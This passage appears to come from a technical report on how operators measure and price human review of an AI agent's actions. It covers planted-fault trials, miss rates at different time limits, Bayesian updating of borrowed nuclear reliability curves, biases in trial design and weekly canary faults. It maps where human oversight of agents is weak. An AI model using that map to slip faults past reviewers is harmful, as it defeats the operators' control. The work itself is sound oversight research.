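The borrowed curve gave a best review time of 8.6 minutes, at a cost of $16.62 per action. With these reviewers, an 8.6-minute review costs four times as much, and the best time is 13.3 minutes, at a cost of about $62. Using 8.6 minutes instead of 13.3 would lose the operator only $5 per action. The larger error is in the borrowed curve's cost estimate, which is about $45 too low. About $32 of the $62 comes from faults that reviewers would miss however long they had.

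The operator can calculate the prices at 2, 5 and 15 minutes directly from the counts, without fitting a curve. If the 15-minute limit is acceptable, the operator can use the $62.50 price without assuming anything about the curve's shape.

The same trial results also apply to a system that blocks unanswered actions. In that system, a fault gets through only if a reviewer approves it, and reviewers approved 6 of the 40 faults they answered, or 15 per cent. The sound copies also show how long people take to approve a good action and how often they block one by mistake, which reactor data could never show.

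If reviewers use all the time they get, reviewing the 6,000 copies takes about 730 hours and costs $66,000. This amount is less than three days of the operator's review costs and losses at $62 per action, so the trial is probably worth it.

### How many faults are enough

Twenty faults per time limit give only a rough estimate of the cost. With 4 misses in 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 6 to 44 per cent, so the cost at 15 minutes could be from $34 to $110. With 20 misses in 100, the range would narrow to $48 to $81.

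Claiming a very low miss rate takes far more planted faults. To be 95 per cent confident that reviewers miss fewer than 1 per cent of faults at a given time limit, an operator needs 299 planted faults and no misses. Reviewers who miss exactly 1 per cent would catch all 299 with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.05. If reviewers miss one fault, the operator needs 473 in total, and if they miss two, it needs 628.

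Good reviewers will often fail this test. Those who miss one fault in 200, half the permitted rate, have only a 22 per cent chance of catching all 299 faults. The test is also expensive, at about $670,000 if one item in 100 has a fault and each item takes 15 minutes to review.

These figures assume that each fault is separate evidence, although a handful of people produced all the answers. Lijo simulated studies with 16 workers and 15 tasks each, in which the effect being measured varied between workers. When the analysis treated the tasks as independent, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 88 per cent of the time. Resampling whole workers raised this to 91 per cent. Leaving out one worker at a time, with a correction for the small number of workers, raised it to 95 per cent. An operator with seven reviewers should expect wider intervals than the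 ones above.

### Updating a borrowed curve

A trial with so few faults could be combined with a nuclear curve through Bayesian updating, which treats the value borrowed from the curve as earlier evidence. Groth, Smith and colleagues, in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, propose it for refining the estimates of existing nuclear methods. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) updated a time-reliability curve with error counts from nine Korean crews and 14 at Halden.

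For a single time limit the calculation is short. If p₀ is the borrowed probability and the analyst decides that it is worth n₀ planted faults, then

updated miss rate = (n₀ × p₀ + misses) / (n₀ + faults)

The borrowed HCR/ORE curve, with a median of 2 minutes and a sigma of 0.7, gives 0.095 at 5 minutes and 0.002 at 15.

| Weight of the borrowed curve (n₀) | Updated miss rate at 5 min | Updated miss rate at 15 min |
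|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The answer depends heavily on n₀, which the trial can't determine. Its value should reflect how closely reactor crews resemble the reviewers, not how much data is behind the nuclear curve. An analyst who chose 200 because the nuclear data set is large would reduce the estimated cost at 15 minutes from $62.50 to $26.50.

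Before averaging, the analyst should check whether the borrowed curve could have produced the results. If the true miss rate at 15 minutes were 0.002, the chance of four or more misses in 20 would be less than one in ten million. With a conflict that large, the analyst should drop the borrowed curve.

If the analyst updates only T½ and σ, the curve will still fall towards zero at long times, however many wrong approvals the trial recorded. The model also needs the floor, m, as a third parameter, with a starting range wide enough for the data to move it.

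Updating works better with an operator's own earlier curve. After a small change to the approval screen, last quarter's results for the same people and faults are reasonable evidence, and a modest n₀ can save a good deal of testing.

### How the trial can mislead

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five AI models as code reviewers. The best scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones, on a scale where 1 means finding every bug with no false alarms. Much of the gap may come from length, since the typical real change had 117 lines and the typical planted one had 5. An operator should plant faults in items as long and untidy as the real ones.

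The type of fault also matters. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers caught 89 per cent of the errors that used another company's figure, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, and between 44 and 67 per cent of the other types. A trial with too many of the easy type would give too low a miss rate.

As a direct check, Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the agent's own faults by the miss rate on independently planted faults. If later audits show that reviewers missed 30 per cent of the agent's faults and 20 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the trial was too easy. This check takes time because the audits must first find the agent's faults.

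Reviewers may also recognise a planted fault. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 airport screeners rate 600 X-rays with projected threats. After a correction for oversampling missed threats, 34 per cent looked wrong, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. Screeners at that airport caught 88 per cent of planted threats, but nobody knows how many they caught because the image looked odd. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people who suspect a test behave differently, so such tests probably overstate detection. An operator can ask reviewers afterwards which items they thought were planted, then compare the catch rates for those items and the rest. If the results affect anyone's job, it is also worth checking whether reviewers start blocking more sound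 actions.

A cheap trial might put faults in a third of its items, which would probably make reviewers look better than they are. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also decide more quickly that nothing is there when targets are rare. The invented trial avoided this problem by keeping faults at 1 per cent, so it needed 6,000 copies. With faults in one copy in ten, it would have cost $6,600, but the measured miss rate might have been far too low.

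Pooling can hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose half the reviewers have a median of 1.5 minutes and the other half 6 minutes, each with a sigma of 0.5 and no floor. Together they look like one group with a median of 3 minutes and a sigma of about 0.85, and they run out of time on 8 per cent of faults with a 10-minute limit. The fast half almost never runs out of time, and the slow half runs out on 15 per cent of faults. The pooled figure is fine for a budget if the system assigns actions at random, but it is too low for a night shift whose only reviewer is slow.

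### When to measure again

If reviewers' pay or the loss per fault changes, the operator can put the new figure into the cost formula without measuring the curve again.

Changes to the faults or to the review itself need a new trial. Ghanem's rule of measuring again after every change of model also covers a new vendor and fine-tuning. Massaiu notes that even a plant's own crew data can go out of date when its procedures change. For AI review, the equivalent changes include a new approval screen or checklist, new kinds of action, and a time limit outside the tested range. New staff or a much longer queue also need a new trial, because the old curve describes other people or a lighter load. A large fall in the agent's fault rate needs one too.

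To notice changes that nobody decided on, such as reviewers slowly losing interest, the operator can keep planting four faults a day in the live queue, with a safeguard that cancels a planted action if someone approves it. At the 13.3-minute limit, reviewers should miss about 4 of the 20 faults planted in a working week. Eight or more misses in a week would be a sensible trigger for a new trial. That will happen in about 4 per cent of weeks if nothing has changed, and in about 65 per cent if the miss rate has doubled.

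The operator also has to replace the planted faults regularly and keep them secret. Otherwise reviewers will learn to recognise them, and the weekly count will improve while the real miss rate stays the same.
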